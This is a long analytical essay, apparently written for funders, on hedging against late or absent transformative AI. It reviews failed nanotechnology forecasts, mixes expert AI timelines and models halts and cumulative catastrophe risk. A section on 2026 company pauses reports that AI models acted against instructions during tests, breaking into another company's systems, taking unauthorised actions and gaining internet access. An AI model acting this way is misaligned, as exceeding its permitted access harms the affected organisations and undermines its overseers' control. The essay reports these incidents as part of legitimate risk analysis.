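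In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. For these dates, he assumed that progress would continue at its current rate and that no smarter-than-human AI would arrive first. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limits that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack those limits.

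His solution was to build AI first. At the current rate he expected AI in 2020, about ten years too late, so he proposed a project to finish it by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He helped to start the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. In a message the following January, Yudkowsky (2001) called AI "much less risky than nanotechnology" and wrote humanity's chance of survival as a product:

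P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(friendly AI is possible) × P(its first builders make it friendly)

He gave humanity no chance if nanotechnology came first. By October he thought smarter-than-human intelligence would most probably arrive between 2008 and 2010, provided that his institute was working on it.

Bostrom argued in 2002, in a related argument without those dates, that early superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology, whereas early nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. This may be right about which should come first, but it makes fear of nanotechnology a reason to hurry superintelligence. If nanotechnology is not close, hurrying adds risk for little benefit. Yudkowsky had also once believed that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent, which he later called a mistake (Yudkowsky 2004). By 2022 he thought misaligned AI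 was almost certain to kill everyone. If his project had met its 2005 target, it would have produced superintelligence, the technology he now fears most, as protection against nanotechnology that did not arrive.

### Why the expectation faded

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, and neither persuaded the other. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules. Smalley answered that these work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make.

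Official reviewers gave the idea little support. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible. They were more concerned that tiny manufactured particles might be toxic. The US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become, and recommended experiments. Governments were spending billions on "nanotechnology" in a much broader sense, which included new materials and electronics, but very little of the money went to assemblers.

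None of these critics proved that assemblers were impossible, but the early forecast dates passed without them, and few people continued to work on the risk. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites Ben Snodin's estimate that the equivalent of about one full-time person worked on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. Snodin, who has a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology, put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible somewhere between 20% and 70%. If it is possible, Snodin's median date was about 2110, roughly a century later than the earlier forecast of even odds by 2012. Snodin thought the previous 35 years of research had made perhaps a tenth of the progress needed, but called all these numbers rough and unstable.

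Snodin gave nanotechnology a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI coming first, and about a 3% chance of arriving by then with AI's help. Snodin got the 3% by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that nanotechnology is possible and a 40% chance that AI would then develop it in time. A funder who gives transformative AI a 70% chance before 2040, as in the earlier examples, would get 14% from the same calculation. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to produce computers so powerful that anyone could build AI by brute force. Nanotechnology now looks more like a possible result of early AI than a large separate risk if AI comes late, so work on it is a poor hedge against late AI.

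### What the failed forecast says about the forecaster

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used this history to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who have long thought about AI risk. Yudkowsky had once been very confident that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone, and now he was very confident of it again. Garfinkel quoted a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would come "no later than 2010". *The Plan to Singularity* was less categorical, leaving about half of the probability for later years. Garfinkel admitted that his examples were cherry-picked and that it might be unfair to bring up one from when Yudkowsky was about twenty, but he did not consider twenty all that young.

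One critic compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to the foolish essays many people write at school. Garfinkel later rejected the comparison because very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel had not seen him discuss what the failed forecast implied for his later ones.

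Another critic answered that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often made no large claims. On this view, Yudkowsky is mainly valuable for showing which ideas to take seriously, and his exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel replied that the community already takes AI risk seriously and now needs to know how large the risk is.

Garfinkel is right that a funder needs odds to divide a budget, and a person can be among the first to see an important problem and still be badly wrong about its odds or its date. But company leaders, many forecasters and some AI researchers now hold short AI timelines too, often for reasons that Yudkowsky did not supply, so a funder who ignored him entirely would probably still have much the same timeline. Garfinkel also chose the nanotechnology example because the forecast failed. A fair test of the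 community's foresight would include its early attention to AI, which looks much better.

### How nanotechnology differed from AI

With both nanotechnology and AI, a small community that read the same books and mailing lists became worried long before most scientists did. Theory was also ahead of demonstration in both fields. Drexler, for example, had worked out what assemblers might do when nobody had built one.

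New results also led to earlier predicted dates. In 1989 IBM researchers spelled the company's name in xenon atoms, and ten years later scientists made chemical bonds by moving atoms mechanically. Yudkowsky took such results as signs that nanotechnology was close, much as the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in 2026 when new models did better than it expected.

According to Snodin, the technique of moving atoms with a microscope has not improved very much since 1989. Nobody had even a crude assembler to improve. By contrast, AI systems have improved for years on the same tests, and in 2026 they solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. An AI forecaster can extend a measured trend and argue about where it leads, whereas Yudkowsky in 1999 had to guess how many unknown steps remained.

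The first steps towards an assembler would also have had few commercial uses, so companies had little reason to fund them. Snodin guessed that only $10–100 million a year was going to research well aimed at advanced nanotechnology. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model, and their large revenues help fund the next one.

This makes it harder to say why nanotechnology did not arrive. Perhaps the engineering was much harder than Drexler's supporters thought, or perhaps hardly anyone tried. If the cause was lack of effort, the precedent is weak evidence about AI, which receives an enormous amount of effort. Hidden difficulty would be more relevant, because AI may also face unknown obstacles before it can transform the economy or take over.

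Drexler's designs for nanotechnology were detailed, but they turned out to be a poor guide to its timing. In 2022 Snodin thought they were arguably a more plausible blueprint for nanotechnology than machine learning was for human-level AI, though AI progress since then has weakened that comparison. The precedent therefore gives a funder some reason to keep a wide range of possible dates for transformative AI, but little reason to doubt that AI is improving quickly.

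### A hedged portfolio for 2000

A funder who accepted Yudkowsky's distribution in 1999 would have given at most a 5% chance to nanotechnology arriving after 2020 or never, which is what happened. Suppose the funder had instead put 80% weight on his distribution and 20% on a much wider one that gave that outcome a 70% chance. The combined probability would have been 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%. Most of that 18% comes from the possibility that Yudkowsky's whole approach was wrong. A forecaster's own distribution may leave this possibility out, so it can be a poor guide to how large a hedge should be.

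The choice of hedge also mattered. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky suggested several hedges in case nanotechnology came before AI, including survival stations in space, an AI designed in advance to run on the powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible, and good relations with Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers. These would have been of little use in the years that followed. He also suggested storing knowledge about AI and computing somewhere likely to survive a nuclear war, which would have some value even without nanotechnology. But most of his ideas guarded against nanotechnology arriving before AI and did not help much if both were late.

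Participants in the 2008 survey made suggestions that depended less on any one forecast. Several wanted fewer nuclear weapons, smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and arsenals that were harder to launch by accident. Others proposed early detection of threats, refuges, and preparation for whole categories of disaster. A funder who had paid for early detection of outbreaks in 2000 would have had something useful when Covid-19 spread around the world in 2020, the last year of Yudkowsky's 95% range. The value of this was foreseeable, since natural pandemics had happened before and the survey's median estimate was a 60% chance that one would kill at least a million people before 2100.

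Some of the early work on nanotechnology carried over to other risks. Snodin, who now uses the name Benedict Bruckamp, went on to the UK AI Security Institute, worked on METR's time-horizon benchmark, and leads model evaluations at SaferAI. Drexler later wrote about AI, and Garfinkel cites him as a critic of one of the arguments for AI risk. The forecast that had made the Singularity Institute's work seem urgent did not hold, but the institute continued. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky has probably greatly increased the number of people who take AI risk seriously.

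These examples suggest that people and general skills carry over better than plans for a particular machine. But the examples are easy to find because the people involved stayed in the field, and some of them might have achieved more by working on AI safety or pandemics from the start. For a funder choosing AI projects today, training a researcher who could later move to another risk is still a safer hedge against AI arriving late than funding a detailed plan for AI systems expected in 2028.

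## How much probability to give to late or no transformative AI

A funder deciding how much to hedge needs to know the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by a given date, such as 2040. An expected date alone does not give this, because a wider spread around the same date makes late arrival more likely. In 2026, informed forecasters' dates for a 50% chance of arrival ranged from 2027 to the 2050s, partly because they were forecasting different things.

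### Ord's case for a wide spread

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Someone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that a peer who disagrees has the more accurate view, but between true peers that should happen about half the time. The other reason is that the experts' own distributions are already wide, even those of people known for short timelines.

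Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood early in 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode, or single most likely year, was 2028, and the median, the year by which the odds are even, was 2030. They differ because the distribution has a long right tail, a stretch of low probability over later years. Such AI cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive many decades from now. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the modal year, and more than a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for the years after January 2037. Someone who heard only the median would not know about that last 24%.

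Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. That leaves a 10% chance that it arrives before about 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2126 or never. In the July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he repeated the 2038 median and said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

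Ord's argument supports a wide distribution better than it supports his particular one. Disagreement among experts shows that some of them must be wrong, but not how much weight each deserves. A wide distribution can also give little probability to late timelines if its median is early. Kokotajlo's wide distribution put less than a quarter of its probability after 2036. Ord's puts more than half there, mainly because its median is eight years later.

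### Different forecasts, different milestones

The newest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work and outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. This second milestone is much closer to transformative AI than the first, which requires only skill at AI research.

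Others who reacted to the same evidence gave similar or somewhat later dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. According to the newsletter Multiplier, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives roughly a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028, and 50% by March 2031. Greenblatt still expects about 40% of the importance of decisions about AI to fall after 2036. It is therefore a poor assumption that all other plans stop mattering once AI research is automated.

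The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group acknowledged that its documentation had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some members were assuming there would be none. It decided that its forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A 50% forecast for 2027 is therefore higher than the probability the group gives to the event actually happening, unless it thinks a slowdown is impossible. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, so the group plainly thinks a slowdown is possible.

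A much later forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 its organisers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement. If the panel does come to agree, the median expert expected this by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

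The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047.

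The question is also unusual because it is about what panelists will agree on. Experts could take years to agree that AGI has arrived, and some might never accept it. The institute had earlier presented the result of a similarly worded LEAP question as the probability that AI would progress rapidly, when it had asked what share of the panel would later say so. It corrected its report after a critic pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

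Answers to another question in the same 2026 survey suggest earlier change. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together these give a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, compared with about 20% for an agreed AGI by roughly the same date. A funder who cares about changes to civilisation could reasonably use the 35% figure.

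### A worked mixture

Ord suggests that a reasonable approach is to mix the distributions of a few experts who disagree. A mixture is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, not of their predicted dates. To calculate the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2040, the funder multiplies the probability from each forecast by that forecast's weight and adds up the results.

A smooth curve through the points Ord gives implies a probability of about 60% that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2035, and 45% by the end of 2040. The LEAP answers imply about 90% and 80%. The 15% and 10% used here for the AI Futures Project are assumptions, chosen to be well below the 24% that Kokotajlo had left for the years after 2036 before the group shortened its forecasts. All of these figures are rounded, and they treat three somewhat different milestones as the same.

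With equal weights, the share left after 2040 is (10 + 45 + 80) / 3 = 45%.

The funder should then adjust the AI Futures forecast for the chance of a deliberate halt, which it excludes. The LEAP and Ord forecasts need no such adjustment, because LEAP asked about the world as it will be, and Ord lists forecasting what *could* happen instead of what *will* happen as a common mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a halt begins before transformative AI arrives and lasts beyond 2040. If *L* is a forecast's late share without a halt and *h* is the chance of the halt, the new late share is *L* + (1 − *L*)*h*. For the AI Futures Project, this gives 10% + 90% × 20% = 28%.

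| Weights: AI Futures / Ord / LEAP | After 2035 | After 2040 | After 2035, with halt | After 2040, with halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 15% | 10% | 32% | 28% |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Equal | 55% | 45% | 61% | 51% |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 44% | 35% | 52% | 44% |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 27% | 21% | 41% | 35% |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 66% | 56% | 69% | 59% |

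The mixtures give a probability of between about 20% and 60% to the years after 2040, so the 30% used in earlier examples is reasonable but towards the low end. The choice of milestone matters less than the weights. If the funder replaces LEAP's AGI question with its question about impact, the panel's probability for the years after 2040 falls from 80% to 65%, and the equal mixture's falls from 45% to 40%.

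The chance of a halt makes the biggest difference to people who expect transformative AI soonest. It adds 14 percentage points to the probability that transformative AI does not arrive by 2040 for someone who gives 80% weight to the AI Futures Project, but only 4 for someone who gives it 20%. These figures assume a 20% chance of a halt, which is an invented number and may be too high. To delay transformative AI past 2040 on the group's timeline, a halt would have to start within a year or two and last more than a decade. A two-year pause would hardly change the probability for anyone who expects transformative AI in 2028. Still, even a 5% chance of a long halt would raise the AI Futures Project's probability from 10% to 14.5%, so a funder who fully trusts the group's technical judgement should not simply copy its numbers.

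### How far to defer

Equal weights would make sense if the three sources were equally reliable and had reached their views independently. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated the AI progress of the past eighteen months more than AI experts did, which is some reason to favour the people with shorter timelines. But this is much weaker evidence about whether to put 10% or 40% of the probability after 2040.

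The forecasts also aren't independent, which is a bigger problem. In November several prominent people moved to shorter timelines within about two weeks. Besides the AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. They were responding largely to METR's report on one company, Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest single source of their own change. A funder who treated these forecasts as separate would count much of the same evidence several times.

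Forecasters also defer to each other. In August Kokotajlo estimated from surveys of Anthropic's staff that the extra speed AI gives to programmers was doubling about every 3.6 months. He used a doubling time of five months in his forecast, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the doubling was slower, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains. Averaging his forecast with theirs would therefore give their opinion extra weight. Averaging the views each person held before deferring to anyone would be better, but few forecasters publish those views.

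These problems make the right weights uncertain, but the probability of late or no transformative AI is still not negligible. Someone who gives just 10% weight each to Ord and LEAP must leave at least 12.5% for the years after 2040, even if the remaining 80% goes to a forecaster who rules out arrival after that date. To get well below 12.5%, they would have to be nearly certain that both of the slower forecasts are wrong. Some people may have arguments good enough to justify that, but it would be hard to defend for a funder who mostly relies on other people's judgement.

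### Allowing for errors in the model

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come partly from a mathematical model, whose output its members don't treat as final. In August the model, run with Brendan Halstead's settings, gave a 70% chance that an automated coder would exist by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This roughly doubled the probability that no automated coder would exist by January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%. Giving 20% weight to a slower model, with only a 40% chance of an automated coder by 2035, would have about the same effect.

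Lifland made a similar adjustment to the group's original 2025 model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He chose 2030 instead because the model might contain mistakes or leave things out, and in August he still thought the later date looked more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment to the newer model, which the group had tested more thoroughly.

Changing a single assumption can move a forecast by 20 months. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modified the AI Futures model to separate two kinds of research judgement. The first is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold in a large one, which researchers can check quickly. The second is judging whether a measured improvement will be valuable in real use, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both equally fast, the modified model gives top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If it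 improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029.

Even the slower version of the model puts transformative AI well before the dates that would count as late. Most adjustments of this kind add a year or two, and making several reasonable parameters slightly more pessimistic does not move the forecast to 2040. The probability of late arrival comes mainly from the possibility that the model omits some obstacle altogether. One cannot use the model to estimate that possibility, so it helps to include forecasts by people who reason differently.

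Forecasts can also be too late, as the AI Futures Project's surprise in November suggests. So a funder should widen the distribution toward both earlier and later dates, which Halstead's adjustment did not do.

### Limits on progress, and the acceleration of 2026

Anyone who expects long timelines needs a reason to think fast progress will stop. Ord offers several in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Much of the past growth in computing power came from companies spending more money and taking over chip capacity that other industries had used. Neither can continue forever, and each further tenfold increase needs more factories, electricity and capital than the last. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, also expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, so people with long timelines are not the only ones who expect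 these slowdowns. Data may also be scarce, because each year's new books and papers add little to what people have already written.

Ord also points out that recent leaps have been mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and an AI can practise millions of times. An AI that learned to run a café this way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Perhaps other skills need new ideas that researchers do not yet have. If huge growth in computing power has not produced transformative AI by the mid-2030s, that would suggest such ideas are missing, and finding them could take decades. This helps to explain how someone can expect rapid progress over the next few years and still have a long right tail in their forecast.

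The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic is evidence against an early slowdown. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the doubling, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Lorica notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Most of the tasks had clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

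In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings and then became more doubtful. METR had not ruled out that Anthropic was running more experiments because it had more chips for them. By one model, doubling this experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, as earlier calculations had assumed. In the same model, a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to keep the newest AI rather than use the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up factor of only about 1.3. The comparison probably understates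 AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli thinks the true figure is somewhat higher.

The cause matters because it affects whether the acceleration will continue. If AI did most of the extra work, better AI will do still more, and progress can keep accelerating. If more chips made much of the difference, progress should slow when chips or money run short. Tadepalli's other objection matters more for late worlds. METR measured the automation of AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything, so evidence that the first step is close should not change their minds much about the second.

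Ord and LEAP's panel made their forecasts before METR published its report. A funder could update them by the method used earlier for the progress of 2026. If the new evidence is twice as likely in worlds where transformative AI comes by 2040 as in worlds where it comes later, the probability of arrival after 2040 falls from 45% to 29% for Ord and from 80% to 67% for LEAP. The equal mixture then falls from 45% to 35%, before any allowance for a halt. In Tadepalli's view the ratio should be closer to one, which would barely change the mixture. A probability between 25% and 50% for arrival after 2040 therefore seems defensible for a funder without strong views, and going below 10% would take unusual confidence.

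### What late arrival means in December 2026

Only a small part of this probability is for AI that never becomes transformative. Ord gives a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than a hundred years away, and the LEAP experts give a 20% chance that there will be no agreed AGI by 2100. Most of the remaining probability is for arrival between 2040 and the end of the century.

A world where transformative AI comes late or never would still have capable AI. Models that can solve famous problems in mathematics already exist, and they would stay in use even if all further development stopped. Even the LEAP experts, whose date for AGI is late, give AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040. Ord also expects a lag between great intelligence and practical competence. A brilliant new system might need six months to 20 years to gain the experience and trust that a senior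 job requires.

This changes how a pandemic funder should use the late share. AI might help an attacker make a pathogen long before it can double the pace of science, so that danger has a separate and much shorter timeline. A 40% chance of late transformative AI therefore implies a 40% chance that people will have to manage biological risk for at least another fourteen years with AI that is already very capable and probably improving, rather than a 40% chance that the risk will stay as it was before AI.

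## If AI development is paused, banned or stalls

Transformative AI might not arrive by 2040 if governments stop it, companies hold back, the money or ideas run out, or a war or pandemic destroys the capacity to build it. These causes would affect the other risks very differently. A treaty between the United States and China to stop AI development would probably come with better relations and a lower risk of nuclear war. A war over Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, would also delay AI, but it would be one of the disasters that a funder of non-AI work wants to prevent.

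### Halts by agreement

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes in detail a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo repeated this in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the plan as slower research, more transparency, and power spread across several companies and countries.

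Plan A would delay superintelligence without stopping AI progress. In a footnote quoted by a commenter, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. AI that can produce such growth is transformative by any ordinary definition, so transformative AI would not arrive late if Plan A succeeded. Within a few years, people funding work on pandemics would face far more powerful biotechnology, but there would also be far more money and AI help for defence.

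Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement that would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research, and verify compliance because the parties do not trust each other. This could lead to advanced AI arriving late, but it would also make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a much larger advantage once everyone else has stopped than it would while everyone else's AI is improving.

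Either plan needs politicians to take superintelligence seriously. The same reader doubted that a typical presidential candidate would connect AI with China at all, and thought the US government was more likely to take over the AI companies. A takeover could lead to a halt, but also to a race between governments.

Some employees of AI companies support slowing down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. This is a more modest request than a halt. One signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

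### Company pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped some of their training twice this year.

| Company | When | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some frontier training | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
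| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The summer pauses followed incidents in which AI systems acted against instructions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

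OpenAI paused training in September after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It then resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No similar incident prompted Anthropic's latest delay. Amodei says the company wanted more time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

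Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff and AI systems can keep improving the methods that the postponed run will use, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

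Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period when AI rapidly improves itself would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a legal requirement would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

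In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants AI companies to stop altogether and compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. None of these measures would delay an arrival expected in 2028 until after 2040. They may still help companies practise slowing down, which Lifland counts in favour of the 14-day wait.

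Competition limits how much longer a company can wait alone. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even if every leading US company stopped, the technology might arrive elsewhere soon afterwards. Amodei also considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiations for a slowdown lasting many years. If China refused, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind, and look for ways to slow China down.

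### Halts without an agreement

A government that feared a rival's lead could turn to sabotage, a more violent way to slow it, by disabling its data centres with a cyberattack or bombing them. The rival could rebuild or retaliate, so a delay of more than ten years would probably require repeated attacks. Two nuclear powers would then be attacking each other's most valuable industry. A funder who had assumed late AI would be calmer than early AI would have badly underestimated the need for work on nuclear war.

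A financial collapse could also slow AI. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) attributes AI progress to rising investment and to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. Investment depends heavily on momentum and market mood, so wolajacy expects a pause would probably turn into an AI winter, a long period of little funding. A crash could have the same effect without a pause, and AI share prices fell sharply this autumn. But OpenAI and Anthropic together already have revenue of over $100 billion a year, so a loss of investor confidence alone would not end their research. Chips would also keep improving during a financial halt, so restarting would get cheaper each year.

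A technical plateau would change the least in other respects. Forethought describes a scenario in which current methods reach their limits, a brief AI winter follows, and fully automated AI research arrives by 2035. By then, AI at today's level would have had about a decade to spread through the economy. Scientific research might go faster, governments might use AI better, and biological risk might be higher. The same would be true of a plateau lasting to 2050, with more time for both the benefits and the dangers to spread.

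A war or pandemic could delay AI by destroying chip factories, power supplies or the skilled workforce. A funder who waits for evidence that AI is late before paying for prevention would then be too late, because the disaster would already have happened. If such disasters cause some of the delays, they are more common in worlds where AI arrives late than in the average future, so estimates of their probability for the average future will be too low for those worlds.

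### How risk adds up during a halt

A state risk builds up for as long as the dangerous condition lasts. If *h* is the probability of catastrophe in one year and stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, and the accumulated risk is:

risk over *T* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 over a century, is about 0.034% a year. At this rate, the two or three days that Anthropic's delay may add carry a pandemic risk of two or three in a million. A long halt carries more risk, especially if existing AI models spread biological knowledge to more people. The annual risk would then change over time, and the chance of surviving the whole halt would be the product of the chances of surviving each year. The table shows Ord's constant rate and two hypothetical paths on which the annual risk rises evenly to five times that rate over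 ten years.

| Annual risk of an existential engineered pandemic | 5-year halt | 20-year halt | 50-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.034% | 0.17% | 0.68% | 1.7% |
| Rises fivefold over ten years, then stays there | 0.37% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| Rises fivefold over ten years, then falls back over the next ten | 0.37% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The rising paths may exaggerate the danger, because Ord's figure covers a century and so should already allow for some improvement in biotechnology. Forethought also notes that AI can strengthen defences as well as help attackers, and weakly expects the wider spread of AI to do more good than harm. Still, the table shows why defences matter more in a longer halt. The two rising paths are identical for the first ten years, but after 50 years the path on which defences catch up has less than half the accumulated risk of the other.

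Stephen McAleese treats engineered pandemics as a step risk rather than a state risk, meaning that the danger comes with a new technology and then passes. This makes sense if strong defences soon follow the dangerous tools. But if people can make a pathogen for decades before anyone can reliably stop it, each year gives attackers another chance and the formula fits well enough.

### Whether a delay lowers total risk

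In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compares how much a year's delay would reduce AI risk with how much it would add to other existential risks. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add a combined 0.003% a year. By these estimates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. If these were the only other risks, McAleese thinks humanity could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence.

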